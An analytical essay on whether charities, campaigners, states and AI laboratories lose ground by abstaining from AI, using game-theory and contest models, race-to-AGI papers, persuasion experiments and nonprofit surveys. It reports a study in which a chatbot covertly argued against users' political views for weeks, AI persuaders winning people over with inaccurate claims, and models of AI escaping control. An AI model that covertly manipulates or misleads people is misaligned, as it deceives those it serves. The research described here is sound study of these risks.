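# When Refusing AI Costs Cautious Groups Ground, and When It Does Not

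## The choice and the argument for using what rivals use

Many organisations that exist to serve a cause distrust artificial intelligence (AI), and many of them face opponents who use it freely. Charities, campaigners, newspapers, cautious states and safety-minded AI laboratories have all had to decide whether to hold back from using it. The usual argument against holding back is that our rivals will use AI, so we must too. This persuades many people who dislike the technology, and some AI laboratories gave a version of it as their reason for existing. Whether the argument is sound depends on the kind of contest.

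A value-driven group is an organisation or state that judges its success by a cause and not mainly by profit or survival. A small, hypothetical example is an environmental charity with six staff that opposes plans to build a data centre, a warehouse-like site housing computers that run AI, on farmland outside a town. Some residents of Ohio are in much the same position. Jessica Sharp, a social worker, is fighting a complex being built yards from her home, and uses generative AI to transcribe meetings with fellow activists and to learn how to do legal research. Jessica Baker, a realtor elsewhere in the state, uses ChatGPT to write requests for public records, according to Gizmodo's *Some Locals Are Using AI to Protest Against Data Centers* (2026).

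The data centre industry has more resources than its opponents. *Big Tech's PR Playbook for Overcoming Data Center Opponents* (Jackson and Totoni, 2026) describes a group called Data Center Watch, which tallies the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed and advertises for researchers to search social media for signs of resistance. Political committees focused on AI had already spent more than $50 million on the 2026 congressional races. The industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, nearly tripled its lobbying spending, as E&E News' *Data centers have a political problem* reports. Much of this is traditional influence, such as mailers, front groups and advertising, and would continue without AI, but some of it is new. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025) presents a method for creating virtual residents from a county's demographic data and using a language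 model to poll them about a proposed data centre. The stated aim is socially responsible planning, but a developer could just as easily use the method to find the county that would object least.

The outcome such a charity fears may already have happened in Southern California. In June 2025 the board of the regional air pollution authority voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. Its staff had expected the rules to prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The authority had received more than 20,000 comments against the rules, compared with a handful for an ordinary agenda item, through CiviClick, a company that markets itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this in a story that GovTech ran as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* (2026).

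The evidence does not fully support that headline. Nobody outside the campaign knows how CiviClick used AI, and its chief executive credits outreach to a list of more than half a million people. When the authority wrote to a small sample of the people named on the letters, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the letters. That is alarming, but five replies are too few to show what share of the 20,000 letters was fake. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to go to court over any penalty on gas appliances, and many residents worried about the cost. Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that environmental and health advocates have since asked officials to investigate.

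The charity could benefit considerably from the same technology. An AI agent is a language model that operates software by itself over many steps. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* describes one that fills in online forms, updates contact records, researches a question and drafts the summary, analyses data, and builds and checks a website. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75. Somebody still has to check the work. A group fighting a planning application may benefit more from help with reading. According to UC Davis, environmental justice advocates, mostly without formal training, spend long hours on impact reports and permit requests that often run to hundreds of pages. A project there is testing AI for this work, and the team acknowledges the irony of using data centres to do it. *The most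 useful AI tools for campaigning* (Daya, 2026) also looks beyond generating social media posts to more practical tools.

### Four ways to abstain

Abstention means declining to use, build, supply or feed an AI system when one could. It covers several acts, though people often argue about it as though it were one.

Most mean a refusal to use AI. The charity's staff read the impact report and write the objections themselves. The charity forgoes any benefit of using AI, while its opponents keep theirs.

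Only those who could build AI, mainly laboratories and states, can refuse to build it. A laboratory that declines to train a stronger model may leave its competitors ahead, although it does not make their models better.

A developer can also refuse to supply a system for certain purposes, such as surveillance, while selling it for others. The effect of refusing depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else will do what the developer refuses to do, with similar results. If the buyer can get an equivalent system from another supplier within a week, the refusal has little practical effect.

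Finally, a group can refuse to let AI read its work, as when a newspaper blocks the programs that gather text for AI companies or a charity keeps its files out of chatbots. The staff policy of Adfree Cities (2025), a small British campaign against outdoor advertising, warns that ChatGPT trains future models on what people type into it unless they opt out.

A group can combine these refusals. A newspaper can block the crawlers and still transcribe its interviews with AI. The charity has no model to build or sell, so it only has to decide whether to use AI and whether to supply it with data. Refusing to use AI mainly affects the group's own abilities, whereas withholding a model, a sale or a body of text can limit what other people can do.

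### The argument in five premises

A group's rival in a given contest is any actor whose gains are the group's losses. The data centre's developer is the charity's rival at the zoning hearing. Another environmental charity may be its ally at the hearing and its rival for a grant the following month.

Relative loss is a fall in a group's share of influence because others grew stronger, even if the group's own abilities did not change. Suppose the charity and the developer's side each file ten submissions. If the developer's side starts filing thirty, the charity's share of the submissions drops from a half to a quarter, though its staff write as well as before.

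With those terms fixed, the argument for adoption runs as follows.

1. AI gives a real advantage in the contest.
2. Rivals will use it.
3. The contest is relative: what a rival gains, the group loses.
4. The group's refusal will not change what rivals do.
5. Using AI does not destroy what the group is for.

Therefore, a group that refuses loses ground it could have kept, and its cause is worse off. Refusal does this harm only where all five premises hold.

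The advantage of using AI varies by task, even within one small office. In its policy, Adfree Cities rates AI as highly applicable to drafting funding proposals, because it fills a skills gap and lets the group send more applications. The group gives large-scale analysis of social media data a very low rating because it does not work at that scale. Producing more also does not always win, and AI-written letters help neither side when officials have already made up their minds. The flood of comments in California came with a victory, but Jackson and Totoni report that commissioners in Henry County, Indiana, approved the rezoning for a data centre even though over 80% of the messages one commissioner received opposed the project.

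The second premise seems to hold in the data-centre fight, provided that rivals use AI in the contest itself. A developer does not win council votes just because its staff summarise internal emails with a chatbot. If rivals did not use AI, a group that also avoided it might miss an opportunity, but it would not fall behind them.

Much charitable work fails the third premise. A food bank that declines AI may pack fewer boxes, which hurts hungry people, but no rival gains those boxes. The argument for adopting AI there has to be that it would help the food bank pack more boxes, and whether rivals use it is irrelevant. A zoning vote is different because the site either gets its permit or does not, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

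Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues for the fourth premise. It claims that even if shame drove public use of AI into decline tomorrow, corporate and military systems would carry on with the same momentum, because they don't depend on everyday users. The essay offers no data for this, and it concedes that its own strategy of engagement is equally unproven. The premise is still hard to doubt for a charity of six people, since no developer will dismiss its consultants because a local group writes its letters without AI. It is much easier to doubt for a large supplier, a major state or several hundred organisations acting together.

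Enthusiasts tend to skip the fifth premise. *There's nothing irrational about resisting AI* (Downes and Mines, 2026) argues that effort has value of its own. It develops the person who makes it, shows others how much something matters, and carries moral weight in a society that prizes hard work. A chatbot's note of condolence may be eloquent, but the recipient can reasonably feel that something is missing. Similarly, a public comment sent to an air authority counts partly because a resident took the trouble to write it, and Planning Magazine describes how AI-generated feedback can game the system that collects such comments. A charity that answered 20,000 generated emails with 20,000 of its own might win the vote while helping to ruin a process it depends on. Using AI to transcribe a meeting carries no such danger, so this premise, too, can hold for one task and fail for another within the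 same campaign.

The argument depends on five premises. A group that gave each a four-in-five chance, and treated them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The premises are not independent, and a one-in-three risk of losing something vital can be reason enough to adopt AI. Still, a group can be confident in each premise and have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Models of contests and experiments in persuasion bear on the advantage from using AI and on who loses by it, while boycotts, arms agreements and joint pledges bear on whether a refusal influences anyone else. The effect of AI use on a group's purpose appears in the reactions of donors and readers, and sometimes only after years of competition.

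### Who holds which position

Sharp, in Ohio, fully accepts the argument. She told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks that Gizmodo repeats, that the developers had a head start of several years and that she is "just going to try to catch up". She intends to use "every tool in my arsenal". Heyman (2026), in *AI won't save nonprofits*, makes a gentler case for adoption that doesn't depend on having a rival. Heyman grants that the concerns are valid and presents AI as a way for nonprofits to become more resilient.

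Others refuse on principle. Jim Lee, the president and publisher of DC Comics, told New York Comic Con in 2025 that the company would not support AI-generated storytelling or artwork, "Not now. Not ever", or at least not while he and Anne DePies run it. DC is a business, so it is an imperfect example of a value-driven group. Someone who takes this position either denies the fifth premise or accepts the loss of ground and thinks it worth bearing. The five-premise argument does not refute the second view, because it establishes only that groups that refuse AI lose ground.

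Another kind of refuser hopes to change what others do. Critics have explained this theory more fully than its supporters have. Decolonial Futures describes an expectation that public abstention will start a "ripple effect" of mass disengagement, followed by regulation. The essay objects that shaming people leads them to hide their use, so nobody can discuss it. The closest practical example is a campaign for a rule that binds everyone. More than 350 environmental organisations, coordinated by groups including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, have asked the US Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres, according to eWeek's *Environmental Groups Demand AI Data Center Ban From US Congress*. Their demand does not require members to give up chatbots. They are trying to overturn the fourth premise by law, which private example would probably fail to do.

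The remaining position is to use AI selectively while demanding a say over it. In Undark's *Abstinence From AI Is Not the Answer* (2026), Cristopher Moore and C. Brandon Ogbunu call for "ownership and control, not abstinence". They compare total refusal to abstinence-only sex education, which did not reduce teenage pregnancy, and warn that refusal would deny poorer communities tools the privileged already use. The comparison is a reason to doubt that telling the public to abstain will work, but it applies less to an organisation, which can set a rule for its own staff and keep to it.

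Several small groups already practise something like this. Adfree Cities has staff ask whether a tool is helping with the work or doing it for them, and whether the climate cost cancels the benefit. City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026) presents the civic journalism group's first AI-driven feature as a tool for people who attend public meetings, whereas other organisations have used AI coverage to replace them. Friends of the Earth's *Harnessing AI for environmental justice* offers campaigners principles for responsible use, and a later slide deck by Friends of the Earth (2026) tells them to concentrate on corporate power and not to judge users. The federation's name therefore appears both on guidance for using AI and on the letter asking Congress to halt data centres. These positions are consistent, but they need explaining, and not every group is ready to do that.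 For *How are environmental non-governmental organizations setting the agenda on artificial intelligence governance?*, Low (2026) interviewed staff at environmental groups and found that all the groups were still writing internal rules on AI or had only just finished. Several interviewees said it could be hard to campaign for measured use of AI while their own organisations had no consistent way of deciding when to use it.

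## How a rival's tool turns into one's own loss

A group that wants a consistent rule for using AI needs to know how much it loses when a rival uses AI, and how much of that loss it could recover by using AI too. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, separates several situations that people confuse when they say "our rivals will use it", though it won't settle the matter.

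### One choice, four games

Suppose the environmental charity and the data centre's developer go into the zoning hearing evenly matched. Winning is worth 10 points to either side, so if neither uses AI, each expects 5. Suppose also that using AI costs 1 point in subscriptions and staff time and triples what a campaign can do, so a side using it alone wins three times in four. That side then expects 6.5 points (7.5 minus 1), and the side that refuses expects 2.5. If both use AI, they are evenly matched again, but each has paid 1 point and expects 4.

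The charity does better by using AI whatever the developer does. It gets 6.5 instead of 5 if the developer refuses AI, and 4 instead of 2.5 if the developer uses it. The developer reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma in which both use AI and get 4, though each would get 5 if both refused.

If the local newspaper made a scandal of any side that used AI alone, the deduction for lone use would rise to 3. A lone user would then expect 4.5, less than the 5 it would get if both refused. The charity would do best to refuse if the developer refused and to use AI if the developer used it. Mutual refusal and mutual use would both be Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

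Two other cases involve no dilemma. If using AI loses a side 3 points whatever the other side does, refusing is always better, and the game is called harmony. If AI saves each side a point, both should use it and both are glad they did, and the game is called deadlock. The table gives the charity's expected points.

| Game | Neither uses AI | Only the charity does | Only the developer does | Both do |
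|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (use costs 1) | 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Stag hunt (use costs 3 alone, 1 together) | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Harmony (use always costs 3) | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Deadlock (use saves 1) | 5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 6 |

A charity that refuses alone falls from 5 points to 2.5 in every row. In the harmony game it should refuse anyway, because joining in would leave it with 2. So even if refusing loses a group ground, that alone doesn't prove the group should stop.

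The games also differ in what would help both sides refuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break a promise to refuse unless it were enforced. In a stag hunt, each side only needs good evidence that the other will refuse too. With many groups, if enough refuse, the rest might follow.

People usually describe the race to build powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. It defines each country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its opponent's. A country that pauses alone therefore loses security by definition, so both race. But this definition has no term for a catastrophe that hits both countries, and adding one can make the game something other than a prisoner's dilemma.

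*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, includes this loss in its model of the race. Let p be the chance that the first superhuman AI escapes control and dooms everyone, W the value of winning the race safely, and D the badness of doom. If neither side builds, both get zero. Building while the other side pauses is therefore worthwhile only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p must be below W/(W + D). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above that, the race is a stag hunt, in which each side does better to pause if the other also pauses.

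How bad it would be to lose to a rival does not appear in that formula, because it matters only when the rival builds. The essay correctly concludes that fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the worse losing would be, the more harm a government risks by trusting its rival, and a government that doubts its rival's word may race for that reason alone.

### Shares of a contest

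The three-in-four odds above come from a simple model of contests. In its basic form, each side's share of success is its own effective effort divided by the two sides' total. The share can be a chance of winning a vote, or a fraction of a pool of grants or of public attention. Economists name the model after Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a version of it to divide profits between two AI firms. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams similarly split a fixed benefit in proportion to their speed.

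If both sides start with an effort of 1, each has half the share. If AI multiplies effort by m and only the rival uses it, the refuser's share falls to 1/(1 + m), which is 45% when m is 1.2, 25% when m is 3, and 9% when m is 10. The loss is entirely relative, because the refuser's own effort is still 1. If both sides adopt AI, m cancels out and each has half again.

A group that uses AI can also lose support. If donors, members or readers object, the group loses a fraction t of its effective effort, called the trust penalty. The developer may avoid this penalty if nobody expected it to behave better. The charity's effective effort is m(1 − t) with AI and 1 without it. Because its share always rises with its own effort, adopting AI increases that share only when m(1 − t) > 1, or equivalently when t < 1 − 1/m.

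If AI triples a group's effort (m = 3), using it beats refusing as long as the fraction of effort lost to objections (t) is below two thirds. A charity that loses half its effort has an effective effort of 1.5 against the developer's 3, which gives it a 33% share, compared with 25% if it refuses. If it loses four fifths, its share drops to 17%, and refusing would have been better. If m is only 1.2, the limit is one sixth, so losing a quarter of its effort would leave the charity with 43%, compared with 45% for refusing. A group should therefore be much more willing to offend its supporters for a tool that transforms its work than for one that saves a few hours a week. The size of t varies with the task and has to be measured by experiment.

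The condition m(1 − t) > 1 doesn't depend on what the developer does, which is a problem for the argument that we must use AI because our rivals will. The charity should adopt AI if the condition holds, even against a developer who does everything by hand, and refuse if it fails, even against one who has automated everything. The developer's adoption makes the charity worse off, but it doesn't make the charity's own adoption any more worthwhile. With m = 3 and t = 0.5, adopting AI gains the charity 10 percentage points if the developer refuses AI (from 50% to 60%) and only 8 if the developer uses it (from 25% to 33%).

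There is an exception when the rival's use changes m or t. Supporters may forgive a group for using AI once everybody uses it. Suppose the charity's penalty is 0.7 if it goes first and 0.4 if it follows the developer. With m = 3, its effective effort from using AI is 0.9 in the first case and 1.8 in the second, so it should adopt AI only after the developer does. Here "they are using it" is a good reason to adopt, because the developer's use has changed what the charity's supporters will tolerate.

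Most such contests start out uneven. If the developer puts in nine times the charity's effort, the charity starts with a 10% share. When only the developer adopts AI, with m = 3, that share falls to under 4%. When both adopt it, the share returns to 10%. Jessica Sharp in Ohio hopes to catch up, but that would only restore the old disadvantage. A small group gains from AI only if the tool helps it more than it helps the rival, or if the group adopts first. If only the charity used AI, its share would rise to 25%.

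The effect of effort on the outcome also varies. The general form of Tullock's model raises each side's effort to a power r before comparing them. With r = 2 and m = 3, a lone refuser has only a 10% chance of winning. With r close to zero, the two sides have nearly equal chances whatever they do, as when a council decides almost at random. The condition for adopting stays the same for any positive r, but the gain from adopting can become too small to bother with.

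Running costs are the most obvious omission. With m = 1.2 and a penalty of 10%, using AI raises the charity's share by about 2 percentage points against a rival that also uses it. If the two compete for $100,000 in grants, the gain is roughly $1,900, which has to cover the subscription and the hours spent checking the output.

The contest model also treats the prize as fixed, so it leaves out harms that both sides share, such as when a council stops reading any letters because both sides send generated ones. It does not apply to work without an opponent, such as the food bank's. It also covers only one contest, but a group that loses now may have less to spend on the next, and such losses can compound over decades.

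### When the race endangers everyone

For the builders of very powerful AI, the shared harm may be larger than anything they are competing for. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

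A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

When n teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team, where e is the level of enmity. But the cut also adds a little risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so teams settle there, or at full safety if that figure is above 1. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless, while greater enmity gives it more to gain.

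The next table shows the chance of disaster from their formulas when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capability is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that learns it is weak will cut its precautions to stay in the race, and a leader that sees someone close behind will cut them to stay ahead. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, all take the same moderate amount of care. This is never more dangerous than the other two conditions, but either of those, knowing only one's own capability or knowing everyone's, can be the more dangerous of the two. With enmity at 1 and μ at 2, two teams face a 33% chance of disaster if they know only their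 own capability and 42% if they also know each other's.

Adding teams can reduce the danger. When skill matters a lot and each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With μ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%.

No team in this model can refuse to race, but the formula shows what would happen if one left. Three ignorant teams, with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, face a 33% chance of disaster. If one leaves and nobody replaces it, the chance falls to zero. This is about the best result abstention could produce, and it assumes that the teams are alike, so the one that leaves is no more careful than those that stay. A laboratory that believes it is unusually careful would reject that assumption.

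The staff and investors of a laboratory that quits might move to its rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, and so raises the risk of doom if AGI arrives. That suggests a laboratory's exit could reduce the danger even if its rivals absorbed all its resources. The paper also finds that beyond a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

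The warning about knowledge looks weaker now than it did in 2013. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose once, without reacting to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily, and the danger begins when the leading AI gets ahead of that research. If the danger is low, only racing is stable. If it is high, "pacing", or keeping level with safety research, is stable and universal racing is not. In between, both are stable. In one worked example from the middle range, a leader whose rival will never slow down earns slightly more by racing (0.3448 per unit of its initial profit) than by slowing down (0.3396), so it races.

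These firms find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. A firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and that prospect deters cheating. If progress inside a laboratory stays hidden for some months, a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, pacing survives only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten that delay.

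Their earlier model in *Racing to Ruin* complicates this, because a firm that stops can't start again, and quick detection tempts each firm to let the other stop first. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be the type that never stops, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster.

Whether states race also depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% chance that the winner loses control of it. In the case with the sharpest odds, a state that pauses alone against an equal rival faces odds of about 4.5 to 1 against it, which gives it an 18% chance of winning. When the winner takes everything, the paper's formulas imply that equal states will race if the catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times what winning is worth.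 Above about 8.9 times, each should pause whatever the other does. Between those figures, each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. When the states are unequal, the leader may pause out of caution while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

### When waiting is worth more than moving first

Investors have long had a financial reason to delay uncertain projects they can't undo. Waiting costs them some income but may save them from a mistake, and it is worth more the worse that mistake could be. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning fails in a race to AGI because a global catastrophe would hit the state that waited as hard as the one that deployed. The harm from a catastrophe therefore cancels out when a state compares waiting with deploying. If the winner also takes everything, the state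 that waited gets nothing.

The cancellation works only if waiting doesn't change the chance of ruin. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the opponent will speed up regardless. Roussel and colleagues assume that states choose before the outcome is fixed, so one state can lower the risk by pausing, and a pause by both removes it. The disagreement is mostly about whether refusal changes what rivals do, which more algebra cannot settle.

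The winner also might not take everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that rivals could use cyberattacks, or the threat of them, to stop a leader from rushing ahead. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, might still make a lead decisive, but it would also increase the chance that no human group stays in control, so winning would be worth little.

Few organisations face a choice like that. Most are deciding whether to release a product or adopt a tool that they could withdraw if it turned out badly. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study this case. Two firms each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it privately and decide later. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one costs the firm money in liability and can be withdrawn after one period. A firm that releases a safe system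 first keeps more than half the market when the other firm enters.

Suppose private tests catch every fault, the chance that a system is unsafe is 55%, and the liability for an unsafe system equals one period's full profit from a safe one. Suppose also that the two firms' risks are moderately correlated (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). Competition aside, releasing an untested system then loses money on average, and the two firms together would earn most by waiting. With the technology and these risks fixed, whether they wait depends on the first mover's share of the market. If it is 90%, each firm releases early whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 70%, it is stable for both to rush or for both to wait, and firms may rush only because they fear missing out. If it is 60%, each firm waits whatever the other does.

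When private tests are weaker, a firm can learn more by watching its rival. Suppose both firms' systems rest on the same underlying model, so that both are safe or both are unsafe. Suppose also that they have a 57% chance of being unsafe, that tests catch 70% of unsafe systems, and that the first mover gets 60% of the market. If one period's full profit is 1, then by the formulas of Choi and colleagues, a firm that releases alone can expect to earn 0.12, while a rival that waits and watches can expect 0.17. The rival could have expected about 0.15 if it had also released early. The waiting firm does better than the first mover because it enters the market only if the first mover's system proves safe.

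Waiting is therefore worth more than moving first when the danger is considerable, a rival's experience is a good guide to one's own, private tests reveal little, and latecomers can still win a fair share of the market. Similarity between the firms' systems can also favor moving first. When private tests are good, a firm has little to learn from its rival, and similar systems are more likely to both be safe and end up sharing a market, which makes it more valuable to arrive first. Firms can also wait longer than is good for them, since each may hold back in the hope that the other will try the technology first.

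Much of this depends on being able to withdraw an unsafe system, because if the harm continues after the first release, the lesson comes too late to be much use. The firms also ignore damage for which they are not liable. Choi and colleagues find that when that damage is very large and the two periods count equally, society does best if neither firm releases early.

A charity often has good reason to wait before adopting a chatbot. If a neighbouring group uses the same one first, the charity can learn from that group's embarrassing errors or angry donors, and it can usually take out the same subscription a year later and get most of the benefit. It has much less reason to wait when a zoning vote is a month away, because the council will have decided before the charity learns anything from its neighbour.

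## What AI adds to campaigning, and what its use costs in trust

A charity that waits a year before adopting a chatbot misses any benefit the tool would have brought to its campaigns, but also avoids any offence it would have caused supporters. Researchers have measured versions of both effects. AI did very well in the persuasion experiments, though in settings that suit it. The trust experiments seem to contradict each other, mostly because they showed people different things.

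### How well a chatbot persuades

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could persuade better than skilled, highly motivated people. The team, many of them at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, covering almost 19,000 text conversations with 6,923 people.

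In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The partner was either an AI model or a person, and the researchers did not say which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders ranged from random survey workers to the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

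| Human persuaders | Number | Opinion shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

For the coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used 54% more factual claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance.

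The AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters because it wrote more, and faster. A debater's typical reply ran to 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, and people tended to change their views more when it made more claims. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were associated with about the same amount of persuasion.

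A group whose reputation rests on being right would have to either check 37 claims per conversation, which would use up much of the time AI saves, or accept that it wins some people over with false claims. The experiment may also have put the humans at a slight disadvantage, because nobody could paste text into the chat. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers had to retype them.

The fourth experiment used real money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years, and compared them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

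Giving away part of a £1 windfall is a much smaller commitment than signing up to a monthly payment. AppcoUK's earlier work for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. A chatbot that is good at persuading people to give pennies might do worse at securing donations like these.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people did with a second £1 bonus about four and a half months later. This fading would matter little to a charity with a council vote next week, but one trying to change how a town thinks about farmland would have to keep repeating the conversations.

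These results give rough values for m, the multiple by which AI raises a group's effort in the contest model. Compared with the canvassers, m is about 1.9 for changing attitudes and 3.2 for small donations. Adoption is worthwhile only when m(1 − t) > 1, so a group that would otherwise hire canvassers could lose nearly half its effective effort to objections and still benefit from using AI to change attitudes. For donations, it could lose over two thirds. Most small charities, however, would otherwise rely on volunteers. Compared with the random survey workers, m is about 2.7, but those workers were strangers to the people they talked to, while local campaigns often depend mainly on neighbours. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

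### Getting people to have the conversation

All of those figures describe people who had already agreed to talk. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines what happens when they haven't. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, while the second and third used an ordinary chatbot. The third group then had one openly persuasive conversation.

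Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved it by 21. (These points are on a different scale from those of Hackenburg and colleagues, so the 21 doesn't mean that this chatbot was the better one.)

The covert chatbot could argue only when a user gave it an opening, so its effect may have been small more because people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot than because covert argument works poorly. Either explanation means much the same for a campaign. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger of AI, because a chatbot can't make anyone sit through an open attempt at persuasion. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, similarly says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people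 to engage is hard.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate receiving a message from accepting it, and compare what chatbots and ordinary campaigning cost to get people to do both. A made-up example shows why the first step matters. Suppose the environmental charity texts a town's 10,000 residents and 2% of them stay for a full conversation with its chatbot. If those 200 people each move by 13 points, average opinion in the town moves by about a quarter of a point. A leaflet that every resident glanced at would have the same effect if it moved each of them by a quarter of a point.

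Chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary political advertisements among people who finish the conversation or advertisement. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found this in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the least. However, a chatbot needs people to cooperate in a conversation, while campaigns can show advertisements to people who never asked for them.

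In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. If every campaign and intelligence agency can get superhuman persuasion, he reasons, its effects ought to be visible by now. That is a fair challenge, but campaigns had barely started trying. In late October 2026, CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that campaigns were still experimenting with AI text conversations, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A group that refused to run a persuasive chatbot in 2026 gave up a tool that works in experiments but had not yet been shown to work in an election.

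### Why so many charities use AI and so few have changed

Charities mostly use AI for more routine work than persuading strangers. Virtuous, a company that sells fundraising software to nonprofits, surveyed 346 of them in late 2025 with Fundraising.AI, a collaborative in the same field. According to NonProfit PRO's *Nonprofit AI Adoption Hits 92%, But Only 7% See Major Impact*, 92% used AI in some way and 7% reported major improvements in what they could do. Another 79% reported small to moderate gains, such as quicker drafts and research.

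Virtuous attributes the gap to how nonprofits use the tools. About 81% used AI individually and ad hoc, and only 4% had documented workflows that a colleague could repeat. Nearly half had no AI policy, so staff were unsure what they could do with donors' data. The NonProfit Times' *Nonprofits Embrace AI, But Little To Show For It So Far* points out that when the one person who knows how to get good results leaves, the nonprofit loses that skill.

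This is plausible, but a company that sells connected systems has an interest in nonprofits believing it. Its chief executive, Gabe Cooper, calls the debate over whether to use AI "largely settled", but 92% adoption shows only that most people have stopped debating it. The organisations with policies and documented workflows may also be better run, and might have improved anyway.

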